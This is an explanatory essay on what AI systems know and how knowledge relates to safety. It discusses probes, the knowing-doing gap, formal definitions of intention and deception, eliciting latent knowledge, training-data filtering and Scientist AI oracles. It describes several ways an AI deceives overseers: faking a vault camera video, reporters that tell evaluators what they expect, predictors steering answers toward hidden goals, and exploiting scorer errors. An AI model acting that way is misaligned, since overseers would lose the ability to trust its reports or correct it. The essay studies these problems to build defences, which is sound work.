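*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions each network received as input.

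When a network was given 100 positions, a linear probe could recover the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the results were reversed, with an R² of 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the shape of the orbit. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network given 100 positions fits ellipses, as Kepler did, while the one given two calculates forces, as Newton did.

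There is a simple reason why two positions might lead to forces. For a planet of mass 1 and a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + F(t)Δt²,

where r is the planet's position and F is the force on it. A network that receives the last two positions can predict the next one if it can work out F. But the same equation is a reason for caution about the probe. One can calculate F by adding and subtracting multiples of the three positions, so a linear probe could recover its components from any network whose activations contain them, even if the network never calculates a force. Liu and colleagues rely on probes, so an intervention on the supposed force would be a useful next step.

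The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so accurate prediction did not require it to represent forces. But it would need something more like Newton's laws to predict what would happen if, for example, someone changed the mass of the sun.

### Stating the right action and taking another

The taxi network could have a good map and still take a wrong turn. Language models can fail more obviously, by writing out the right action and then taking a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

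Schmied and colleagues tested it with a *bandit* task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several buttons that give random rewards. The agent has to try the buttons to learn which has the highest average reward. A standard method scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons the agent has tried less often. The agent then presses the button with the highest score. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google language model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 versions of the task for 50 steps each.

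The model correctly calculated which button had the highest score in 87 per cent of cases, but it both did this and pressed that button in only 21 per cent. In another 58 per cent, it calculated correctly but pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. The paper describes the 21 and 58 per cent as shares of the correct calculations, but they appear to be shares of all cases, since the results for correct calculations add up to 87 per cent. If so, the model pressed the right button after 24 per cent of its correct calculations.

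Schmied and colleagues then trained smaller Gemma 2 models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever reasoning and actions lead to higher rewards. After 30,000 updates, the models' rewards were closer to those of the best policy, and the smallest model tried more of the buttons. Its average result at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game. They say that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their main results cover rewards and exploration, and do not repeat the comparison between what the 27B model calculates and what it does.

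Much of the problem was that the models gathered too little information. When Schmied and colleagues had the 27B model try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the standard method. It could choose well among buttons it had tried, but when left to explore on its own, it rarely tried new ones, even after calculating that it should.

*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three buttons on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. The model identified the best button in only 13.7 per cent of steps and pressed it in 41.6 per cent of those, not much better than the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random. A version trained to read scientific papers more efficiently did slightly better, identifying the best button in 16.5 per cent of steps and pressing it in 50.3 per cent of those.

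A newer study separates errors of belief from errors of action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, a language model that reasons in text before it answers, move around a small maze to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step the model received a complete text map of the maze. Over 3,194 decisions, they used probes to estimate the probability q(s) that the model assigned to each state s, and used its choices to estimate how much it valued the result of each action, V(s, a). They define the *belief-action gap* for the chosen action a* as

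R = maxₐ Σ q(s)V(s, a) − Σ q(s)V(s, a*).

This is the expected value the model loses by not taking the best action according to its own beliefs. It is zero if the model takes that action, even if its beliefs are false.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The probes located it less accurately after it had reasoned, so its beliefs had not become more precise. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model act on its information.

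The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on the estimated values. For states outside the training data, these values predicted the model's action 29 per cent of the time before reasoning and 45 per cent after it. Guessing among the four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time, so some of the measured gap may be error in the estimates. The clearest evidence is three examples in which the model, when asked, correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but still chose to move that way.

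Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's actions. When they inserted its reasoning from one decision into another, its action followed the inserted text. Editing its activations gave only limited control over its actions, even though probes could decode a good deal of information from those activations. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, editing the board state represented in its activations changed its moves.

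All these tests of the knowing-doing gap used small or older models, so their results, especially the 2025 figures, may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026, which are far more capable agents.

### What one may say that a system knows

If a probe could always calculate the right answer from a network's internal state, the network would know the answer in the logicians' thin sense, because that state would occur only in situations where that answer is right. Real probes make mistakes, so they support only the weaker claim that the state carries information about the fact, in a form that a mechanism as simple as the probe can use.

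A successful intervention supports a claim about belief. When Beckmann and colleagues gave the taxi network the pattern for another intersection, it made a move that would have succeeded if the taxi had been there. According to success semantics, the network then falsely believed it was at that intersection. A correlation between pattern and location could not justify this claim, because the two no longer matched. But the claim covers only the kinds of situation in which someone has tried the intervention. A failed intervention proves little, since the network may also store the fact somewhere else.

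If a model reports a wall and then walks into it, the model has information that it can use to answer a question but did not use to choose a move. Saying what the system can use the information for is more informative than asking whether it really knows that the wall is there. We cannot tell from bad behavior alone which part of the system is at fault, as the taxi network shows.

A probe could help Flint check whether his vacuum cleaner understands human psychology, because the machine would not have to do anything with the information. But he would first have to decide which psychological facts to look for and collect examples to train the probe. If he looked for them in the wrong form, as researchers did when they looked for black and white discs in Othello-GPT, he might wrongly conclude that the machine had no information about them.

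## Stating what an AI system should do in terms of what it knows

A rule for an AI system can be about the world or about what the system knows of it. "Never say anything false" is about the world. By Moses's principle, a system that always obeys this rule can only make statements it knows are true. Even an ignorant system can obey "Say what you believe", because that rule is about the system's own beliefs. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call obeying the first rule truthfulness and obeying the second honesty. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. If the linesmen make a mistake and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful. A referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes is also honest.

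Rules about harm raise the same choice. A nurse who gives a patient a drug that nobody knows is contaminated harms the patient without intending to. To apply this distinction to a machine, we need a definition of intention that someone could check the machine against.

### Intending an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends to cause an outcome by acting if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided it too were guaranteed to cause that outcome.

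In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer pays 100 and the garage is worth 60 to Bob, he gains 40 by starting the fire and nothing by leaving the garage alone. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would gain 100 by leaving the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain nothing by leaving the garage alone, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

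The formal version uses a causal model that includes the agent's decision and its utility U. An agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y held at the values it would have under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies this. Ward and colleagues also allow Y to be held fixed in only some circumstances, again as few as possible. An agent intends each outcome in such a set. This covers people who act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but not the charity's newsletter, which she would receive as a side effect.

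The agent's own model determines these expected values. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because in his model the pedestrian and his uncle are different people. To intend an outcome, an agent must therefore represent the outcome, how its decision affects the outcome, and how the outcome affects its utility.

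A rule against intended harm would not protect Alice's car. Some lawyers use a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what a person intends. A rule against foreseen harm would protect the car if the system represented the effect of the fire on it, even if the car made no difference to the system's utility. But a system whose model left out parked cars would break neither rule. To cover that case, a rule would have to refer to what the system could have found out.

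Because it is hard to examine a machine's causal model, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral test, by which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent acts optimally after every such guarantee and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better. They tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin, so by this test it had intended to get him an ambulance.

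But GPT-4 also translated some French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for. Telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed changes its input in other ways too, so the test can give the wrong result.

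### Deceiving someone

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward and other co-authors introduced in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Here an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

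The first example is a small war game. A commander's army is strong with probability 0.9, and only the commander can see whether it is. The commander defends or retreats, and the enemy, who sees this choice, wants to attack only a weak army. The commander gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one. Suppose the enemy attacks armies that retreat and leaves alone those that defend.

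| Commander's policy | Expected points | Expected points if the enemy never attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The commander does best by always defending, and the enemy does best by not attacking a defending army, since nine out of ten are strong. When the army is weak, all three conditions hold. The enemy falsely believes that the army is strong, because it holds back as it would if it had seen a strong army, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The commander intends to make the enemy hold back, because the honest policy would be better (3.0 against 2.9) if the enemy were going to hold back anyway. The commander does not believe that the army is strong, because seeing that it is weak makes no difference to what the commander does.

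Always defending is deceptive only if the commander can see the army's strength. A commander who could not see it would still do best by always defending, and the enemy would still be wrong about weak armies. But that commander would be defending because it usually suits the army. The only other simple policy, always retreating, would earn just 2.1 points even if the enemy never attacked.

To deceive in this sense, a system must represent how its action affects the other agent's decision, but it doesn't need a concept of belief. The definition leaves out falsehoods that make no difference to what the listener does. If a chatbot knowingly gives someone the wrong date for a battle, and he would act the same way whatever date he heard, then by this definition he has no belief about the date. The chatbot therefore hasn't deceived him, though most people would say it had lied.

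Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents that do not deceive. Their program starts with a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with policies that pass a check for deception in every possible circumstance. It found the best honest policy in both of their test games. However, the check has to determine whether φ is true, which is easy in a simulated game but may be impossible for the questions people most want to ask an advanced system.

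### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that contains a diamond, a camera, and machinery too complicated for a person to operate. A *predictor* takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. Another program then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. These actions might stop a thief, but they might also let him take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look just as good in both cases.

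To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft, the predictor must have worked out that something will block the lens. The owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report what it knows in cases like this. The predictor's activations carry information about the theft, but that information is not yet usable by the owner.

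An obvious method is to train a *reporter*, a program that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about it. People can supply correct answers only for break-ins they understand, so the owner trains the reporter on those and hopes its answers will also be correct for the others. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's internal information about the diamond into words. The *human simulator* computes what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

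If people judge all of 1,000 training cases correctly, both reporters get perfect scores. If people judge ten cases wrongly, the human simulator still gets a perfect score, but the direct translator loses ten points because its correct answers don't match theirs. When a thief later puts a picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

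Friedl and colleagues count an answer to a question about a variable Y as honest if, in the agent's own model, no other value of Y is more probable given what the agent has observed. They prove that, under certain conditions, if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, as long as they can tell which answers are true.

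Their other results concern questions that developers cannot always judge. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will say what the evaluator would conclude. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent. This second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to training methods that do not favor one agent over another that performs equally well, and it proves only that honesty is not guaranteed, without showing that it is unlikely. A method that examined how the agent reaches its answers might still produce an honest agent.

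### A remedy and its counterexample

Christiano and colleagues test remedies with a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a situation where it would fail. The situation only has to be possible, because they want a method that works however capable AI systems become.

One remedy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9 to fake the video. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has used them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

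But training might instead produce a reporter that imitates a far more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator, because the operator can only use flaws that a person could think of. If the vault's AI system later exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows, the reporter would still answer that the diamond was safe.

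AI assistants could teach people more about transistors, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. A network might learn such facts in training with much less computation than it takes to explain them to people.

Other remedies penalize features of the reporter, such as its complexity. Favoring simpler reporters could rule out the human simulator, which has to contain a model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours. This fails if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, because the dictionary could then become longer than the model of a person, which stays the same size however complex the predictor is.

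### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would be well on the way to solving ELK or would clearly understand why it was hard. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) acknowledges that ELK is still not fully resolved. Researchers have made more progress on easier versions of the problem.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studied three kinds of model with a secret, including some that concealed the user's gender and some that would only hint at a secret word. An auditor then tried to discover the secret. One method was to ask for it directly, write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. This succeeded very often on two of the three kinds, but almost nothing worked on the models with a secret word. The researchers could score these attempts because they knew the secrets,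 whereas the owner of the vault cannot look up whether the diamond is there.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a model's own judgments in place of human answers. This brought out more of the model's ability than examples labeled by people did on one task where language models far outperform people, guessing the gender of a blog's author. But the method did no better than random guessing when the task was to pick the better of two poems and the researchers counted whichever one mentioned the sun as the right answer. The method can recover only distinctions that are already prominent in the model.

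Truth may not be the most prominent distinction. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested prompts and probes on data with another very noticeable feature, and all of them did worse. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but did not solve the problem. What a person would believe about the diamond in the vault could easily be such a feature.

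*MechELK* (2026) adds a step that checks whether a decoded feature affects the model's answers, and reports 34 per cent fewer false positives than direct probing. At that rate, 50 false reports of hidden knowledge would fall to 33. That would be a useful improvement, but 33 errors would still be too many for anyone to trust a single report about the diamond.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different remedy. During training, the model learns how good the evaluator is in each case. When the model is used, it is meant to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. This could go wrong because the model might take an ideal evaluator to be someone who checks all hundred flaws, like the thorough observer in the last counterexample, rather than someone who knows everything the model knows.

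The argument in *Safety from Honesty* does not require a full solution. The paper proposes a predictor that has to explain its answers in natural language and is penalized for giving inconsistent probabilities. It acknowledges that a hidden process inside the network could still learn to give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter most for safety.

### When the concepts do not match

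Even if a system reports everything it knows, people may not be able to tell from the report where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person whose model has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", and a predictor that represents what is at each point in space. Translation is simple in this case, because one can search the points for the diamond and see which of the person's descriptions fits. But the predictor might divide up the world in ways that match no human concept, and a translation could then be very long or hard to recognize as correct.

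In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that what people value depends on variables in their own models of the world, not on anything they observe directly. For example, an owner who wants his diamond to be safe cares about a good video of it only as evidence that it is safe. To pursue his goal, an AI system has to work out which part of its own model, if any, corresponds to "the diamond". A more accurate model does not settle this, because the question is what the owner's concept refers to.

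If an agent's model changes, its goal may be undefined in the new model, because the goal was defined over the states of the old one. De Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*.

For example, many eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, which could flow from place to place but could not be created or destroyed. Suppose an agent with this theory has the goal of keeping the amount of caloric in a workshop constant. It can do this by letting none through the walls. It then learns that there is no such fluid and that friction produces heat. It could still let no heat through the walls, but the workshop would get hotter whenever the machines ran, or it could keep the amount of heat constant by letting some out. These were the same goal in the old theory, and the new theory does not determine which one the agent should pursue.

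De Blanc considers ways to translate such a goal by matching the states of the new model to those of the old one. This should work well for the diamond, since each arrangement of atoms puts the diamond either inside the vault or outside. For caloric, the agent would need to know why its designers wanted the amount of caloric kept constant. If they were worried about fire, for instance, the agent should let the heat out.

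The formal definitions of honesty and intention avoid this problem by assumption. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, and Ward and colleagues assume that an observer who infers an agent's intentions uses the same causal model of the environment as the agent. If a system has no variable for Alice's car, we must decide which combination of its variables corresponds to the car before we can ask whether the system intended to destroy the car.

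### Checking plans with an extracted model

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could help with safety. Some proposals for safe AI check each plan against an accurate model of the environment before an agent carries it out. But developers may be able to train very capable agents before they can build such models. Extracting the models from the agents could avoid this problem, because the models would improve as the agents did.

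An inspector needs a model of the real environment to check what a plan will do, and the agent's own model to check whether the agent is honest or what it intends. To extract the agent's model, he must assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to it. That assumption is weaker than assuming that the agent is right about the world, but it is hard to check. If the agent makes an odd choice, the inspector can't tell from that choice alone whether it has a false belief or has planned badly.

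Even the agent's own transition probabilities would not always show what it intends. The formal definition of intention uses a counterfactual in which the agent does something else but an outcome keeps the value it would have had under the agent's actual policy. Transition probabilities generally aren't enough to work out such counterfactuals, as the machine with two buttons showed. The behavioral test avoids this problem, but it works only if the inspector can guarantee an outcome without changing anything else the agent responds to.

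In the vault example, extraction runs into the original problem. An inspector who wants a model that includes the diamond has to give the agent goals about the diamond and know that it is good at achieving them. If he uses the camera to check whether it succeeds, an agent that has learned to fake the video will seem just as competent as one that protects the diamond. He might then extract an accurate model of what the camera will show and mistake it for a model of where the diamond will be.

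The proposal is more promising where people can observe the whole state and agree on how to describe it, such as in a warehouse with reliable sensors on every shelf. The inspector could measure how often the agent succeeds, extract a model from its choices, and use the model to check new plans. The model may miss rare accidents, so he would still have to test for them separately.

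## Limiting what an AI system can do by limiting what it knows

A rule against harm or deception tells a system not to do something it could do. Developers can also try to keep the system from knowing enough to do it. The argument for this approach has three premises:

1. A harmful task requires certain knowledge.
2. The system lacks that knowledge.
3. The system cannot get the knowledge in time.

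If all three premises are true, the system cannot do the task except by luck. For example, the combination to Maisy's safe has ten digits, so a single guess has one chance in ten billion of being right. At one guess a second, she would need more than 300 years to try every combination. But if the lock clicks whenever she enters a correct digit, she can find each digit in at most ten tries and the whole combination in at most 100. She starts out equally ignorant in both cases, but the clicking lock makes the third premise false.

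### Which tasks need knowledge

The first premise resembles Moses's principle that an agent must know whatever is necessary for its action. But that principle applies to requirements an agent never breaks, and an attempt to do harm doesn't have to succeed every time. An agent that can't tell which of two doors is the exit still gets out half the time by guessing, so ignorance is a strong barrier only when guesses almost always fail.

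The premise also has to cover every way of doing the task, since a burglar who doesn't know a safe's combination may know how to drill through its door.

Removing harmful text from training data has worked better in some cases than in others. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that this is because some harmful behavior needs hardly any specific knowledge. A model learns precise scientific knowledge from a small share of its training documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors.

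### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested the second premise by training language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The filter targeted specialist biology that is fairly harmless itself, as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8 to 9 per cent of all documents.

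Measuring whether a model lacks knowledge is hard. The standard test has four options per question, so random guessing should score 25 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model assesses each answer without seeing the others.

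The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but retained some ability. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Models can learn even from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some French from short phrases in them. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless test case and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent fraction was only about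 one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse at biology or other subjects.

In this experiment, the models trained on filtered tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This suggests that a model may not need to understand dangerous requests in order to refuse them.

Developers also need to identify the right text to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that one filter caught 98 per cent of its targets, but that only 44 per cent of what it removed was relevant. As an alternative, the paper explores confining the unwanted knowledge to particular parameters during training and then deleting those parameters. It cites evidence that this can work even when developers have identified only half of the harmful examples.

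Other methods try to remove knowledge after training. One, *circuit breaking*, scrambles the activations that harmful text produces inside the network. In O'Brien and colleagues' ordinary tests, it did about as well as filtering. But the filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge more than ten times as long as models treated only after training, likely because these treatments leave much of the knowledge in the network and only make it harder to use, whereas a filtered model never learned it. With either approach, people who have enough resources and can modify the model may still be able to restore the missing knowledge.

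### Getting the missing knowledge

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their models trained on filtered data answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can easily look up dangerous information, a person could usually find it without the model. They also suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge out of a model and let the model consult it in a separate database only when working for trusted users. Whether the third premise holds would then depend on who controls the database.

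A system may also work out missing knowledge from what it already knows, or run experiments to discover it. It has a reason to do so only if the knowledge would help it achieve its goal. The value of information measures how much it would help, if we know all the probabilities and payoffs. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a test that needs only a diagram of the situation.

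A *causal influence diagram* has three kinds of node. *Decision nodes* represent choices the agent makes, *utility nodes* represent what it tries to maximize, and *chance nodes* represent other facts. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the value of the node at the arrow's start before choosing. All other arrows run from causes to effects.

Suppose a system has to answer one yes-or-no question, and each answer is equally likely to be correct. The scorer accepts the correct answer nine times out of ten and otherwise accepts the wrong one. The diagram is

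correct answer → accepted answer → score ← system's answer.

The system's answer is the decision, the score is the utility, and the other two nodes are chance nodes. To find out whether the system could gain by observing a chance node that its decision does not affect:

1. Add an arrow from that node to the decision.
2. Treat the decision and everything else the system observes as known.
3. Look for an open path from the node to a utility that the decision affects, following arrows in either direction.

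A node in the middle of a path normally blocks the path if the node is known. But if two arrows on the path point into the node, it blocks the path unless it, or something it affects, is known. Observing the fact may help if at least one path is open, but can't if every path is blocked, whatever the probabilities are.

The accepted answer has an arrow directly to the score, so observing it may help the agent. Observing the correct answer may also help, because its path to the score goes through the accepted answer, which is unknown.

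If the system already observes the accepted answer, it gains nothing by also learning the correct answer. Observing the accepted answer blocks two paths from the correct answer to the score, one that goes through the accepted answer alone and one that goes first to the system's own answer and then back through the accepted answer. A third path goes through the system's answer alone, and it is blocked because that answer is also known.

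Consistent with the diagram, the system scores 50 per cent on average if it observes neither fact, 90 per cent if it observes only the correct answer, and 100 per cent if it observes the accepted answer, with or without the correct one. A system that already knows the correct answer can still gain by studying the scorer. That gain would disappear if the scorer never made mistakes, but the diagram would look the same, so an open path shows only that an observation could be valuable.

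An earlier version of this work, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), called a reason to observe something an *observation incentive*. The test assumes that the diagram is correct and that the agent makes a single decision as well as possible. It doesn't show whether the agent can get the information.

Everitt and colleagues also show that hiding a fact from a system may not stop it from affecting the system's decisions. In their example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades and gives it each applicant's school but not their race. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects later grades, so the best predictions can still depend on race. To prevent this, the university would have to hide the school too.

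### A system that knows much and does not act

Removing knowledge makes a system less useful, since a model that knows no medicine can't help a doctor. The opposite approach is to build a system that knows a great deal but does not act on it. One example is an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system called Scientist AI.

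*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, which includes knowledge, with *affordances*, the actions available to it, and *goal-directedness*, a preference for some outcomes over others. Someone with complete paralysis, for example, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Filtering training data reduces a system's intelligence in one area. Scientist AI instead limits the system's affordances to giving probabilities and tries to eliminate its goals. The design assumes that a system can understand the world deeply without preferring some outcomes over others.

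The system has two parts. One generates theories that explain the available data. The other estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to simpler theories and to those that fit the data better. If one theory gives an action a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and an equally weighted theory gives it no chance, the system would report 5 per cent. A system that settled on the second theory would report zero.

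Bengio and colleagues want to use such a system to help scientists and to check the actions that other AI systems propose. It would block any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeded a set limit. They say the checker must be at least as capable as the system it checks. This makes filtering and checking hard to combine in one model, because a checker that knows no biology can't recognize a dangerous biology experiment.

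They also argue that each properly stated question has one correct probability given the data, so the predictor has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. But a real network only approximates that probability, and its errors could in principle serve a hidden goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses this possibility with *consequence-invariant* training, which never rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about. It proves, under certain assumptions, that

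Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The predictors that training could start from can be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

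The paper argues that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It also argues that C is probably small because nothing in the training favors such predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure R or C for a real system. The bound also measures danger by what one could infer from the training data, so it offers no protection against hazards that the data gives no reason to expect.

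### Predictions that change the outcome

An oracle affects the world whenever people act on its answers. Suppose depositors will panic if a predictor gives their bank more than a 50 per cent chance of failing. The bank has a 95 per cent chance of failing if they panic and a 5 per cent chance if they don't. Publishing either "5 per cent" or "95 per cent" would be accurate, so the predictor could make the bank likely or unlikely to fail without making an error. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that a predictor rewarded for long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

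The first reply is to train the predictor on fixed data, so that it gains nothing by influencing events. This removes a reason to prefer a bank failure, but it doesn't determine which of the two accurate predictions to publish.

They also suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. For the bank, the answer is 5 per cent. But people want predictions they can use, and acting on a prediction may make it wrong. If every driver reads a forecast made this way that one of two roads will be jammed, the jam will be on the other road. The assumption that nobody sees the prediction might also contradict the data. The probability would then be undefined, as it was for the agent that was certain it would not take the $10. Bengio and colleagues would reject questions whose assumptions are impossible or extremely improbable.

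*Safety from Honesty* gives a more direct reply. The predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible prediction, and a separate program chooses among those that would be accurate once published. The program uses explicit rules that people can inspect. If the rule is to choose the safest prediction, it would publish "5 per cent" for the bank. If no prediction would be accurate, it can choose one that comes close. This seems to be the best of the three replies, although someone still has to decide which outcomes the rules should favor.

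### Predictions that others turn into actions

A predictor with no goals of its own can still help a user pursue theirs. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answers and report the results. The predictor and its user would then together form an agent, even though the predictor alone can only state probabilities. This fits McCarthy and Hayes's observation that what an automaton can do depends on where one draws its boundary.

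Bengio and colleagues would have another copy of the predictor check each question and answer for risk, and withhold the answer if the risk is too high. They admit that technical measures are not enough and also call for laws, regulation and international treaties. The guarantee in *Safety from Honesty* covers only the predictor's own possible misalignment, not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining the predictor with independent verification and controls on the whole system.

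In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio argued that developers could turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice. They also think it may come too late, because the most capable systems are advancing quickly and very expensive to match.
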